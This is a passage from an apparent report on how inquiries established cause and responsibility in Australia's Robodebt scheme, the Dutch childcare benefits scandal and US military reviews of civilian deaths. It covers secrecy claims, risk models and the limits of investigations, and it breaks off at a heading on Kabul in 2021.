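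The scheme continued for another eight months. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income was steady. The government then settled a second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. Each earlier concession had helped the person who complained but left everyone else's debts in place. If an agency repeatedly concedes cases just before a hearing, the pattern is therefore worth investigating, even without a judgment.

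### What earlier inquiries were refused

A Senate committee asked for the legal advice, and the government refused, claiming public interest immunity. InnovationAus' *Govt keeps robodebt advice secret* reports that the committee was "not convinced" that disclosure could harm the public interest. The committee had no practical way to make the government comply.

Freedom-of-information requests were no more successful. According to a Federal Court of Australia judgment, in May 2017 Human Services identified 13 documents that matched a request by Justin Warren, an IT expert, but refused to release them on grounds that included an exemption for cabinet documents. Warren was still fighting the refusal in court in September 2023, two months after the royal commission reported.

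O'Donovan (2023), in *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution?*, explains why the cabinet exemption is hard to overcome. It protects documents by type, regardless of content, and covers even drafts and proposals that never reached cabinet. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, used it to refuse campaigners access to the Executive Minute. The agency argued that nobody had "officially disclosed" cabinet's role in approving Robodebt, even though the scheme was publicly controversial at the time.

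In August 2022, the government appointed a former judge, Catherine Holmes, to lead the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission used its powers of compulsion to issue 180 notices to produce documents and 200 notices to give information. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

The commission obtained the legal advice partly through compulsion, but O'Donovan notes that its work also depended on a selective waiver of legal professional privilege. The privilege belonged to the Commonwealth as the client, so a new government could waive it for advice given to its predecessor. A government investigating its own decisions would have less reason to do so.

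Even with all these documents, the commission had little direct evidence of who decided what. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explains in a summary that its report quotes emails and briefings at length for this reason. Holmes recommended that the public service set standards for documenting important decisions and discussions.

### Public interest immunity in practice

A government can claim immunity in two ways. In a *contents claim*, it argues that disclosing particular information would do harm, for example by identifying an intelligence source. In a *class claim*, it argues that a whole type of document should stay confidential, whatever each one contains. Cabinet papers are the usual example. The argument is that ministers need to disagree in private and defend the result together in public, and that officials will write more candid advice if they expect nobody else to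 read it.

Whoever decides the claim weighs the interest in confidentiality against the need for the document. In November 2022, the Commonwealth's lawyer asked Holmes to weigh each cabinet document separately and cited cases in which courts had upheld cabinet confidentiality. Counsel assisting the commission replied that some of the documents might not reveal cabinet's deliberations. He also argued that without such documents the commission could not answer the questions the government had set it. The dispute delayed public hearings of senior officials.

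The commission obtained and published much of this material, including the contents of the Executive Minute and the budget proposal, but the government kept parts of other documents redacted. In December 2022 Morrison's lawyer objected that the redactions were unfair to him, because he could not explain a decision by referring to a document the public could not see. Holmes said she was "puzzled" by the application. She thought he had a good argument about three items but did not accept it for the rest. Immunity belongs to the government as a whole, so a former minister cannot waive it to defend himself. An investigator may therefore need to hear that defence in private.

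Whether an investigator may read a document is a separate question from whether the public may. Virginia Bell decided the first question in 2026 for the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion (*Rulings and Directions*), after the government claimed immunity over cabinet documents on the funding of its domestic intelligence agency. AAP's *Royal commission rejects bid to keep documents secret* reports that Bell rejected the claim but said the documents would not be released publicly. Agreeing at the start to keep documents confidential can make it easier for an investigator to see them.

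An inquiry that has obtained documents may still face a secrecy claim when it tries to use them. The Commission of Inquiry into Queensland's Child Safety System's *Ruling on Claims of Public Interest Immunity* (2026) deals with forty documents that two state departments had already produced. The state made a class claim against disclosing them only when the inquiry's lawyers wanted to use them as evidence at a hearing.

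Holmes came to doubt the main argument for cabinet secrecy, that the risk of disclosure makes officials' advice less candid, because she had seen no candid advice in the Robodebt papers. She recommended repealing the cabinet exemption in the freedom-of-information law and keeping a cabinet document confidential only where an identifiable public interest justified it. O'Donovan calls Robodebt the "ideal control experiment" because officials expected secrecy and still did not write frank advice.

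That overstates the evidence. Robodebt shows that secrecy does not guarantee candour, but it cannot show how officials would write in other cases if they expected publication. The case against *blanket* secrecy is stronger, because the Executive Minute was refused without anyone weighing its contents.

### Documents that proved knowledge and documents that proved causation

| Evidence | What it showed about knowledge | What it showed about causation |
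|---|---|---|
| The 2014 advice and the Executive Minute | Officials and ministers had notice of the legal problem | Nothing about whether a particular debt was wrong |
| The Executive Minute compared with the budget proposal | Averaging had stayed in the plan | How an unlawful method reached cabinet without a warning |
| Pilot results and the January 2017 figures | Officials could see how often the scheme relied on averages | Averaging produced most of the debts |
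| Payslips and the debt calculation | Nothing about what officials knew | How much of one person's debt came from averaging |
| The 2018 draft and the 2019 advice | The warnings had continued | Earlier disclosure might have ended the scheme sooner |

The comparison in the second row was particularly useful because it was evidence against some officials' claim that the plan had changed between February and March 2015 so that it no longer needed legislation. Both documents provided for exactly 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The department could not have reviewed so many people so cheaply without averaging. Holmes concluded that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

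It is harder to establish whether concealing the advice prolonged the scheme. Lawyers Weekly quotes the commission's view that if Social Services had shared the Clayton Utz draft in August 2018, "it should have caused" Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General earlier. The commission was describing what a responsible department would have done. But Human Services received clear advice from the government's solicitors in March 2019 and did not brief the Solicitor-General until August, so it might well have delayed in 2018 too.

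### What the commission found about debts and deaths

Holmes found that Robodebt was neither fair nor legal. She also found dishonesty and collusion to keep its lack of a legal basis from coming to light. The published totals describe the scale of the harm, but they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 381,000 people | Those due a refund, worth $746 million in total |
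| $1.751 billion | Debts the government wrote off |
| More than 500,000 people | Victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* |

None of these is a count of people who, like Mia, owed nothing. The government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, without working out what each person would have owed on their real income. Some of those people had probably been overpaid. Cancelling the debts was the right remedy for an unlawful method, but it means nobody knows how far the demands exceeded what people owed.

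The commission was more careful in what it said about deaths. RNZ (2023) reports that the commission identified at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". The mothers of two young men who died, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, testified. Eureka Street reports that the commission heard evidence that the scheme was "a factor" in the deaths, which suggests it contributed to them but leaves room for other causes.

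AAP quotes a more direct passage, in which Holmes refers to people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them". Both descriptions can be true, since a factor can be a but-for cause without being the only cause. The commission did not estimate the total number of such deaths, and Services Australia could not supply figures. An estimate would need to compare deaths among people who received a debt notice with deaths among similar recipients who did not.

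The departments could have looked into this while the scheme was running. They may have reviewed individual deaths, but the commission found that these deaths did not lead either department to review the debts as a whole.

### A late inquiry and what followed

The main criticism of relying on a royal commission is that it comes late and depends on a government willing to call one. Newspapers were reporting false debts by December 2016, but the commission did not begin until August 2022, almost three years after the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It began only after the coalition that introduced Robodebt lost office to the Labor Party, which had promised a commission during the election campaign. Labor had been in opposition throughout the scheme and had an obvious political interest in examining it.

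Nobody except the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had managed to obtain the documents, which is a reason to strengthen the bodies already in place when a harm begins. The commission recommended that agency heads and their staff have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, that the Ombudsman log all communications with an agency under investigation, and that the tribunal publish significant first-level decisions. It also recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Publishing Robodebt's averaging rule would have let outside lawyers compare it with the statute in 2015.

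Holmes also wrote a sealed chapter in which she referred people to other bodies for investigation. Canberra Daily reports that the chapter was released nearly two and a half years later. She referred six people, including Morrison and the former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a new federal agency. In April 2024 the NACC decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation began in April 2025.

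The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the report, Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, including by leaving the 2014 advice out of the first response. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

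Holmes had made much harsher findings about those four in the sealed chapter. The new investigation examined all six people and 33 other witnesses at private hearings, but the documents it obtained from the two departments largely duplicated the royal commission's. Both inquiries applied the same standard of proof but reached different conclusions about what people had intended, which investigators often cannot prove with a dated email.

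Holmes had concluded that Campbell told PwC not to deliver its report. The anti-corruption investigators demanded PwC's records of any such instruction and received eight documents, but none recorded one. Someone could have given the instruction orally, but the lack of a record left less evidence for a finding against Campbell.

The referrals to the NACC will not lead to any prosecutions. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions from the NACC's investigation could not be used as evidence there. Investigators who compel people to answer may therefore learn more about what happened while making it harder to convict anyone. The public service's separate disciplinary process ended in 2024 with fines and demotions.

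The new evidence helped the victims. The government had settled their class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Most of the settlement's headline value of about $1.8 billion was refunds and cancelled debts. After the royal commission revealed what officials had known, the victims' lawyers challenged the settlement and sought further damages. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

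## Separating the algorithm from policy and officials: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt, where an averaging rule could create a false debt without anyone exercising judgement, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had several causes that worked together. Between 2005 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A harsh reading of the law, group fraud investigations and a blacklist all harmed parents, as did a machine-learning model that helped choose whose claims officials would check. People often blame the whole scandal on the model, although it did not exist until 2013.

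### How a small mistake became a large debt

The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the final amount after the year ended. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until October 2019, officials read the law to mean that a parent who had left a small part of that contribution unpaid, or could not document it, could lose the entire benefit. The highest administrative court upheld this reading for years before abandoning it that month.

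Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000 of it. The parents owe the other €2,000 but pay only €1,800. Under a proportional rule, they would keep the benefit in proportion to the share of the bill that was paid, or €10,000 × 11,800 / 12,000 = €9,833, and repay €167. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they would have to repay the full €10,000. That reading is therefore a but-for cause of nearly the whole debt, however the office came to check this family.

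A large debt could bring a second penalty. Officials could decide that a parent had acted with "intent or gross negligence", and they sometimes did so automatically when the debt passed a certain amount. The parent then lost the right to a repayment plan based on what they could afford, and some parents fell below the subsistence level.

### How the office chose whom to check

In a letter to parliament of 8 December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, describes several routes to a manual check. The table's last column also draws on later corrections.

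| Route | How it worked | Link to the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Software ranked new applications and changes by their risk of error | It was the model |
| High-benefit check | A simple rule picked claims above a set amount | Used data prepared for the model, but not its scores |
| Group fraud investigations | Officials investigated a childcare provider, then usually checked the parents who used it | Scores played a part in a few cases |
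| Blacklist and watch list | Officials registered suspected fraudsters and marked some for repeated checks | Cases from the blacklist's predecessor helped train the model |

The group investigations relied on tip-offs and database searches. In 2014, the tax authority found false deductions in 120 to 150 tax returns linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The benefits office then pulled the data of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit, which did not require a risk model. This group included 6,047 people who had claimed childcare benefit. The office's own analysis found that a shared location was more likely to explain any abuse than nationality. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reports that it could not establish why a suspicion about 150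 people had led to a search covering a whole nationality.

The blacklist, known by its Dutch initials, FSV, covered far more than childcare benefits. Tax authority staff were told to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Officials also put about half of those registered on a watch list and checked every new application or change these people made. The junior minister could not explain why officials put some people on the watch list and not others.

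### What the model did

The benefits office's own staff built the model, so the office was vendor, integrator and operator. It used the model from April 2013 to November 2019, for childcare and rent benefits, and formally retired it in July 2020. A letter of 26 November 2021 from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) explains the monthly routine:

1. The model gave each pending application or change a score from 0 to 1. For childcare it considered a few dozen indicators, such as income, debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance from home to the childcare provider. The average score was 0.05.
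2. The office sent the highest-scoring cases to officials, as many as they had time to check. It skipped some, for example if the parent already had an objection under way.
3. Payment waited for the check. A new applicant might get nothing for several months, while an existing claimant kept the old amount but not a requested increase.
4. An official asked for documents and decided what the parent was entitled to.

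The official could not see the score or the reason for it, so automation bias is a less likely explanation for harsh decisions than if a fraud score had appeared on the screen. Officials may still have been suspicious of these claimants, because the office's systems filed their cases as "high risk". An investigator would want to know whether officials could see that label as well as the claimant's nationality, which was visible to them.

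The model used nationality more narrowly than many reports suggest. One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch, counting dual nationals as Dutch, and raised the score of those who were not. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority still had 1.4 million people's dual nationality on file in 2018 and links this to their chances of getting the benefit. The data protection authority found that keeping this information was unlawful, but also that the model did not use it. Officials did look up second nationalities in group investigations.

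The office removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Another indicator measured how long ago the applicant had received a citizen service number. According to the office's own privacy assessment, this was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis sent to parliament in April 2022, reports that the median time since receiving the number was 2 years for people selected for a childcare check and 28 years for all claimants. An investigator who searched only for a field called "nationality" would have missed this indicator.

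Staff trained the model on applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and later added the results of checks that the model itself had prompted. If an official stopped a benefit over a missing document, that application was presumably added as an incorrect example. The model would then learn to flag people like those the strict rules had caught. This limits how far anyone can separate the algorithm from the policy, since a more lenient reading of the law would have produced different training examples.

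### What each inquiry could examine

The data protection authority had the best view of the model. It demanded documents, visited the benefits office twice, interviewed staff and inspected the systems. It obtained eight of the model's scorecards, dated March 2016 to April 2019, which list the indicators and their weights. In July 2020 it found that the office had broken the law by keeping records of dual nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It called the last two discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these violations in 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021) and another €3.7 million over the blacklist in 2022 (DutchNews.nl, 2022). It was investigating whether the office had processed personal data lawfully, so it did not calculate how many families the model had harmed.

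A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath, including the prime minister, Mark Rutte. In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), the committee found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also found that even "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation, as quoted by the Associated Press. The committee blamed parliament as lawmaker and the courts as well as the tax authority, according to a government response (Staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2020). The government resigned over the report in January 2021.

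Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) put the model at the centre of public attention. Amnesty argued that discrimination had been central to the model's design from the start, and called for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores for law enforcement. It wrote this a month before the government released more than seventy documents about the model. But Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of answers about the report, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

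The 2024 inquiry had parliament's strongest investigative powers and a much wider subject, the government's whole approach to fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) quotes its conclusion that those in power were "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights". The inquiry also criticised the model for using indicators without statistical relevance, failing to correct for bias and treating people unequally. It noted that the office had built the model to find mistakes but had confused mistakes with fraud, an error made by the people using the scores.

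### Records withheld, deleted or wrongly described

Parents had trouble getting even their own files. In late 2019, some received files in which the tax authority had blacked out most of the pages. Without the reasons for a decision, they could not tell whether officials had lost a document, misread the law or suspected their childcare provider. At a hearing transcribed by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked how the authority could establish whether it had treated people properly if it could not supply their files. The same question applies to anyone trying to determine the model's role in a single case.

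In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo did not become public until October 2020. The memo is strong evidence of what the office's managers had been told, but it did not address the model.

Ministers also withheld documents from parliament on the ground that they contained officials' "personal policy views". An inquiry that wants to know who had been warned needs to see officials' views that a policy is too harsh, although withholding such views is usually defended on the same grounds as cabinet confidentiality. When the government resigned, it promised to stop using this ground to refuse parliament information.

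Some of the evidence about the model had disappeared or was wrong:

- In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it had no data on Dutch claimants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. It corrected this in April 2019.
- In 2013 an official had requested monthly counts of claimants by nationality. The official later deleted the searches, citing privacy law. One result survived because another copy was in an employee's own files or mailbox.
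- The office had not documented the model's training before March 2016. It could not recover usable data for 2013 or the indicator scores for 2014.

In the letter of 8 December 2021, the junior minister wrongly told parliament that the group investigations had not used the model. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected this in the next letter on the subject, reporting that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments of possible fraud. The data protection authority had already reported in July 2020 that investigators sometimes requested the scores. Anyone who compared that report with the December 2021 letter, both of them public, could have noticed the contradiction.

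The government then hired the consultancy PwC to trace where the scores had gone. According to a summary by the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), scores had contributed to at least six group investigations. In one of these, the office checked 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. PwC could not reconstruct how often staff had requested scores informally, because nobody had logged the requests. PwC studied only the spread of the scores and stated that its report was not about how the model worked.

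### Whether the algorithm caused the scandal

The model cannot have caused the earliest cases. Uijlenbroek, the former head of the tax authority, says in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* (2020) that many parents got into trouble between 2010 and 2015. The model started in April 2013, when the all-or-nothing reading was already in use.

*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in January 2024, gives the results of childcare checks that followed selection by the model from 2014 to 2019.

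| Result of the check | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 6,155 | 24% |
| No change | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit increased | 1,813 | 7% |

The checks covered 20,022 people, and the agency that compensates parents had recognised 4,451 of them as victims. That is roughly the maximum number of recognised victims the model could have harmed by selecting them, excluding 2013 and the few group investigations that used its scores. It is about one in six of the 26,000 parents usually mentioned, although the two figures use different definitions. The number harmed by the model's selection is probably lower, because some of the 4,451 will have been harmed through another route or in a different year.

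The evidence for the model's role is strongest at the first step. If the office held back a new applicant's payment only because of a high score, the model was a but-for cause of the delay. If an official then stopped the benefit over a trivial fault, the model may have contributed, but so did the reading of the law and often the official's procedure. The office stopped the benefits of 6,332 people after asking for documents but without sending the reminder that the law required when a parent had not replied in full. There is no sign that the model made any difference for families caught in an ordinary group investigation.

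Discrimination also occurred outside the algorithm. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, reports odds ratios comparing the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with those for other people. In 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for the model, 5.60 for the simple high-benefit check and 16.10 for the group investigations. The group investigations depended most on officials and were also the most unequal. These ratios alone do not separate the effect of descent from that of low income or living alone, so they do not establish why selection was unequal.

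*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, tried to measure what happened after selection by comparing 600 childcare claims chosen by the model with 600 chosen by the high-benefit check. Officials treated the two groups much alike. In the model's cases they telephoned slightly more often (96 against 77) and sent more reminders, but also marked more claimants for future manual checks (233 against 186). Outside a subgroup chosen because its members were recognised victims, the shares of victims were almost identical, at 146 and 145 out of 500.

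This suggests that the harsh treatment did not depend on the model. But the office checked everyone in both groups, so the study cannot show what would have happened to the model's group without a check. The researchers also picked equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so the samples cannot show whether one route led to more stopped benefits. The researchers did not judge whether any decision was correct. Two outside professors reviewed the design and results, but the office's own staff read the files.

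The official analysis of April 2022 makes a bolder counterfactual claim, that changing one characteristic of a selected person would probably have left them in the highest risk group. It bases this on the many indicators on which the selected group differed from other claimants, but group averages can't show what would have happened to each person. One change might have moved someone just above the cut-off out of the group, as could happen in Rotterdam's model. The analysis also says that nobody can isolate one indicator's effect across the years, because the indicators interacted and their weights kept changing. That is a fair objection to a single figure for the whole period, but investigators could still test one month at a time if the office still has that month's model and data.

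A better way to estimate the model's effect would be to compare families just above and just below the score at which officials ran out of time for checks. As an invented example, suppose that in one month officials had time to check only the claims scoring above 0.74. Families scoring 0.75 would be much like those scoring 0.73, except that officials checked only the first group. If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second later faced a wrongful repayment, the probability of necessity would be (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.30, or 60%, for the harmed families just above the cut-off. The office meant early checks to prevent larger repayments later. If some of them did, 60% would be a minimum.

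To compare families just above and just below the cut-off, an investigator would need each month's full list of scores and the cut-off, a record of every other reason for checking a family, and both groups' later repayments. The result would apply only to families near the cut-off. Files from the office's random checks could also show how often a check alone led to a stopped benefit for an ordinary family. None of the published analyses makes either comparison.

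### Compensation in 2025 and 2026

Parents do not have to prove what part the model played to receive compensation. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and can claim more if their losses were greater. The redress agency compensates people harmed by bias or by the harshness of the system, including those whose problems began when the model selected them. Families therefore do not have to reconstruct decisions whose records the state may have lost, but compensation decisions do little to establish the model's role.

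Payment has been slow. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024. One couple were still fighting to get their children back from foster care. Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, became the junior minister responsible for redress in December 2024 and has held the post since, apart from a short break in 2025.

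People on the blacklist have a separate compensation scheme. DutchNews.nl's *Cash compensation for 13,000 people on tax office blacklist* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the tax authority had paid almost 13,000 people sums from €375 to more than €1,000. The authority had considered more than 300,000 people potential fraudsters, but the finance ministry said most had suffered no disadvantage and would get only an apology. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 2021 statement that about half of those registered also went on the watch list, which exposed them to repeated checks.

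As of December 2024, the government had not decided whether to compensate people specifically for the use of the model, and it was testing a new model to select rent benefit claims for checks. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

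## Military reviews of civilian deaths and the effect of classification

When a military strike kills civilians, the command that carried it out usually holds the records, appoints the investigator, approves the findings and decides how much to publish. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had to answer to an outside regulator.

### From a report of harm to a published result

The US Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets out the procedure for reviewing civilian deaths. Regional commands such as Central Command, which covers the Middle East, carry out the reviews.

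1. *Report.* A pilot, an analyst, a relative, a charity or a journalist reports possible harm. A civilian harm assessment cell at the command collects the details, including the date, the time and the exact place.
2. *Initial review.* The cell compares the report with records of US operations. If it finds no operation that could have caused the harm, it can recommend stopping there.
3. *Assessment.* Reviewers decide whether a US operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians and, if so, how many and how. Commands used to call this a credibility assessment.
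4. *Command investigation.* A commander can order one as well as an assessment or instead of it, for instance if the case is complex or may involve misconduct.
5. *Legal review.* A military lawyer checks that the investigation followed the rules and that the evidence supports its findings. The commander can then approve, change or reject them.
6. *Release.* The command publishes results at least quarterly, unless it has grounds to withhold them.

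*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation review that Congress required, explains that an assessment mainly establishes what happened, while an investigation can establish why. Determining a targeting program's causal role would therefore usually require an investigation, which is the optional fourth step.

Most command investigations follow the U.S. Army's *AR 15–6* (2016), even when other services are involved. A commander appoints the investigator, usually a single officer, who should outrank the people under investigation. The officer can question soldiers and collect military records, but needs the right clearance, and sometimes separate permission, to see the most sensitive ones. The officer cannot subpoena a software company, so unless the military's contract includes a right to the vendor's logs,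 the officer has to ask for them.

The rules bar anyone directly involved in a strike from assessing it, but they don't require an investigator from outside the command. One practical reason to allow investigations within the command is that a commander can order witnesses to cooperate and can correct a dangerous procedure the same day, though the same commander may have approved that procedure.

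The 2023 rules made it easier for reviewers to accept a report of harm. A report meets the standard if there is reason to believe that a US operation hurt civilians and no better reason to believe otherwise. Reviewers do not need video or satellite images to confirm it. The rules also cover every operation, however secret, so a unit can't refuse an assessment because its work is secret.

### What the staff cuts changed

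The rules remain in force, but the Pentagon has lost most of the people who applied them. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the civilian-protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen by the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists to function, but it kept one. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) says Central Command started with 10 rather than 16, perhaps because it counts the team differently, but also reports that one person remained.

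The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials told The Intercept that the center may not investigate major incidents, including the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The military had published no report on that strike by late August.

The cuts affect the process from its first step. When the monitoring group Airwars tried to report civilian deaths from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Southern Command had no way to receive the information. In May, Central Command's chief said his command could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions.

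The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Defense Department might no longer comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Army had stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025. Without it, investigators will find it harder to check whether a fault in one strike also appeared in earlier ones.

The DoD Inspector General also found slow hiring and poor oversight from before 2025, so the cuts do not explain every weakness. No part of the 2022 reform plan was ever fully in place. Wes Bryant, who used to run the center's assessments, told The Intercept (2026) that the Inspector General's report was "completely whitewashed" because it ignored a deliberate effort to shut the program down.

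The center has also developed an AI assistant that analyses data about where civilians live and work during an operation. It reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. The assistant may help prevent deaths, but it cannot replace someone who can interview a survivor afterwards. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff, and Defense One reported in August that a partial revival could come soon.

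### How often investigators visited the site

Researchers from Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict examined 228 US military investigations of reported civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. They also interviewed current and former officers and officials. The files showed a site visit in only 16% of cases and an interview with a civilian witness in 21.5%, according to two summaries of the study, The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) and Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*.

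Some investigators had good reasons for staying away, such as ongoing fighting. A few brought witnesses to a safer place or asked local people for photographs. But investigators rarely explained why they had not done these things, and their superiors accepted their conclusions anyway. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command released the files, so they may not be typical of all investigations.

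The *New York Times* later used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain files from an earlier step in the process. Azmat Khan's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021) drew on 1,311 of these confidential assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. The files recorded one site visit and two cases in which anyone interviewed survivors or witnesses.

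These rates are far lower than in the Columbia study, mainly because assessments are desk reviews and most reports never reach a full investigation. Reviewers often rejected a report because video showed no bodies, but the footage was sometimes too short to be informative, and overhead video cannot show bodies under a collapsed roof.

Khan also visited more than 100 sites, where misidentification of the target was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. According to the military's own files, misidentification caused 4% of the cases it had accepted. Khan did not choose the sites at random, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a review that relies on the original intelligence will have difficulty discovering that the intelligence was wrong. A commentary in Inkstick makes this point about the Pentagon, which long relied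 on its own classified reports and used the same information to choose a target and to decide who had died there.

McNerney and colleagues reached similar conclusions after interviewing more than 80 officials, officers and charity staff and reading assessments, investigations and strike data. They found that the military's real standard for accepting a report was "higher than advertised" and that officials often dismissed reports without asking outside sources enough questions. They also cite an internal military review, which found that 58% of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017 came from external reports. People directly involved in a strike often never saw the investigation's results, so they could not learn from them.

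A 2017 strike in Mosul, Iraq, shows what a ground investigation can add to surveillance video. A US aircraft dropped one bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building, which collapsed and killed more than 100 civilians. Surveillance had not shown that families were sheltering on the lower floors. A team of twelve investigators spent several weeks on the case and inspected the site twice. They concluded that the bomb had set off explosives stored by Islamic State. If so, the building would not have collapsed without both the bomb and the explosives. The video alone could not have established whether explosives were there or how many people died.

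### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The US military first said that its forces had fired at people threatening them, and that there might have been "collateral damage" to a nearby medical facility. Two days later the US commander, General John Campbell, said that Afghan troops had asked for the strike. The next day he told the Senate that the US had made the decision and had hit the hospital by mistake.

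MSF had evidence that the military could not easily dismiss. It had sent the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan officials four days before the attack. Its staff logged their calls to military contacts during the attack, and said that nobody had been fighting from the hospital grounds. MSF published this account in November 2015.

Campbell appointed a general from outside his command to lead the US investigation. The team interviewed more than 65 people, including hospital staff, and the military released a redacted report in April 2016. It found that the crew had meant to attack an Afghan intelligence building, which the Taliban were thought to have seized, several hundred metres away. The errors had accumulated:

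- The aircraft took off early for an emergency elsewhere, without a full briefing or the list of places it must not attack.
- Its data link failed, so it could not send video or receive electronic updates.
- After avoiding a missile, it flew a wider circle. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an empty field.
- The crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital.
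- When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to their choice.

The last error is the reverse of automation bias. The system's first reading was plainly wrong, which probably made the crew less willing to believe the second, correct one. The system therefore contributed to the mistake and later failed to prevent the attack. An investigator who had only the final reading might have concluded that the equipment worked and the crew alone was at fault.

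The crew also gave the hospital's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, but nobody there matched them to the no-strike list. By the military's timeline, an officer received MSF's first warning at 2:20 a.m., 12 minutes into the attack, and headquarters realised the mistake at 2:37, just after the firing ended. Acting faster on that warning could have saved some of the victims. MSF said the attack lasted about an hour, twice the military's figure.

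The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. MSF wanted an international fact-finding commission to conduct an independent inquiry, but the commission did not get the consent it needed from the US and Afghan governments. The charity's evidence helped correct the public account, but the military's investigation remains the only source on the decisions made inside the aircraft and at headquarters.

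### Kabul, August 2021

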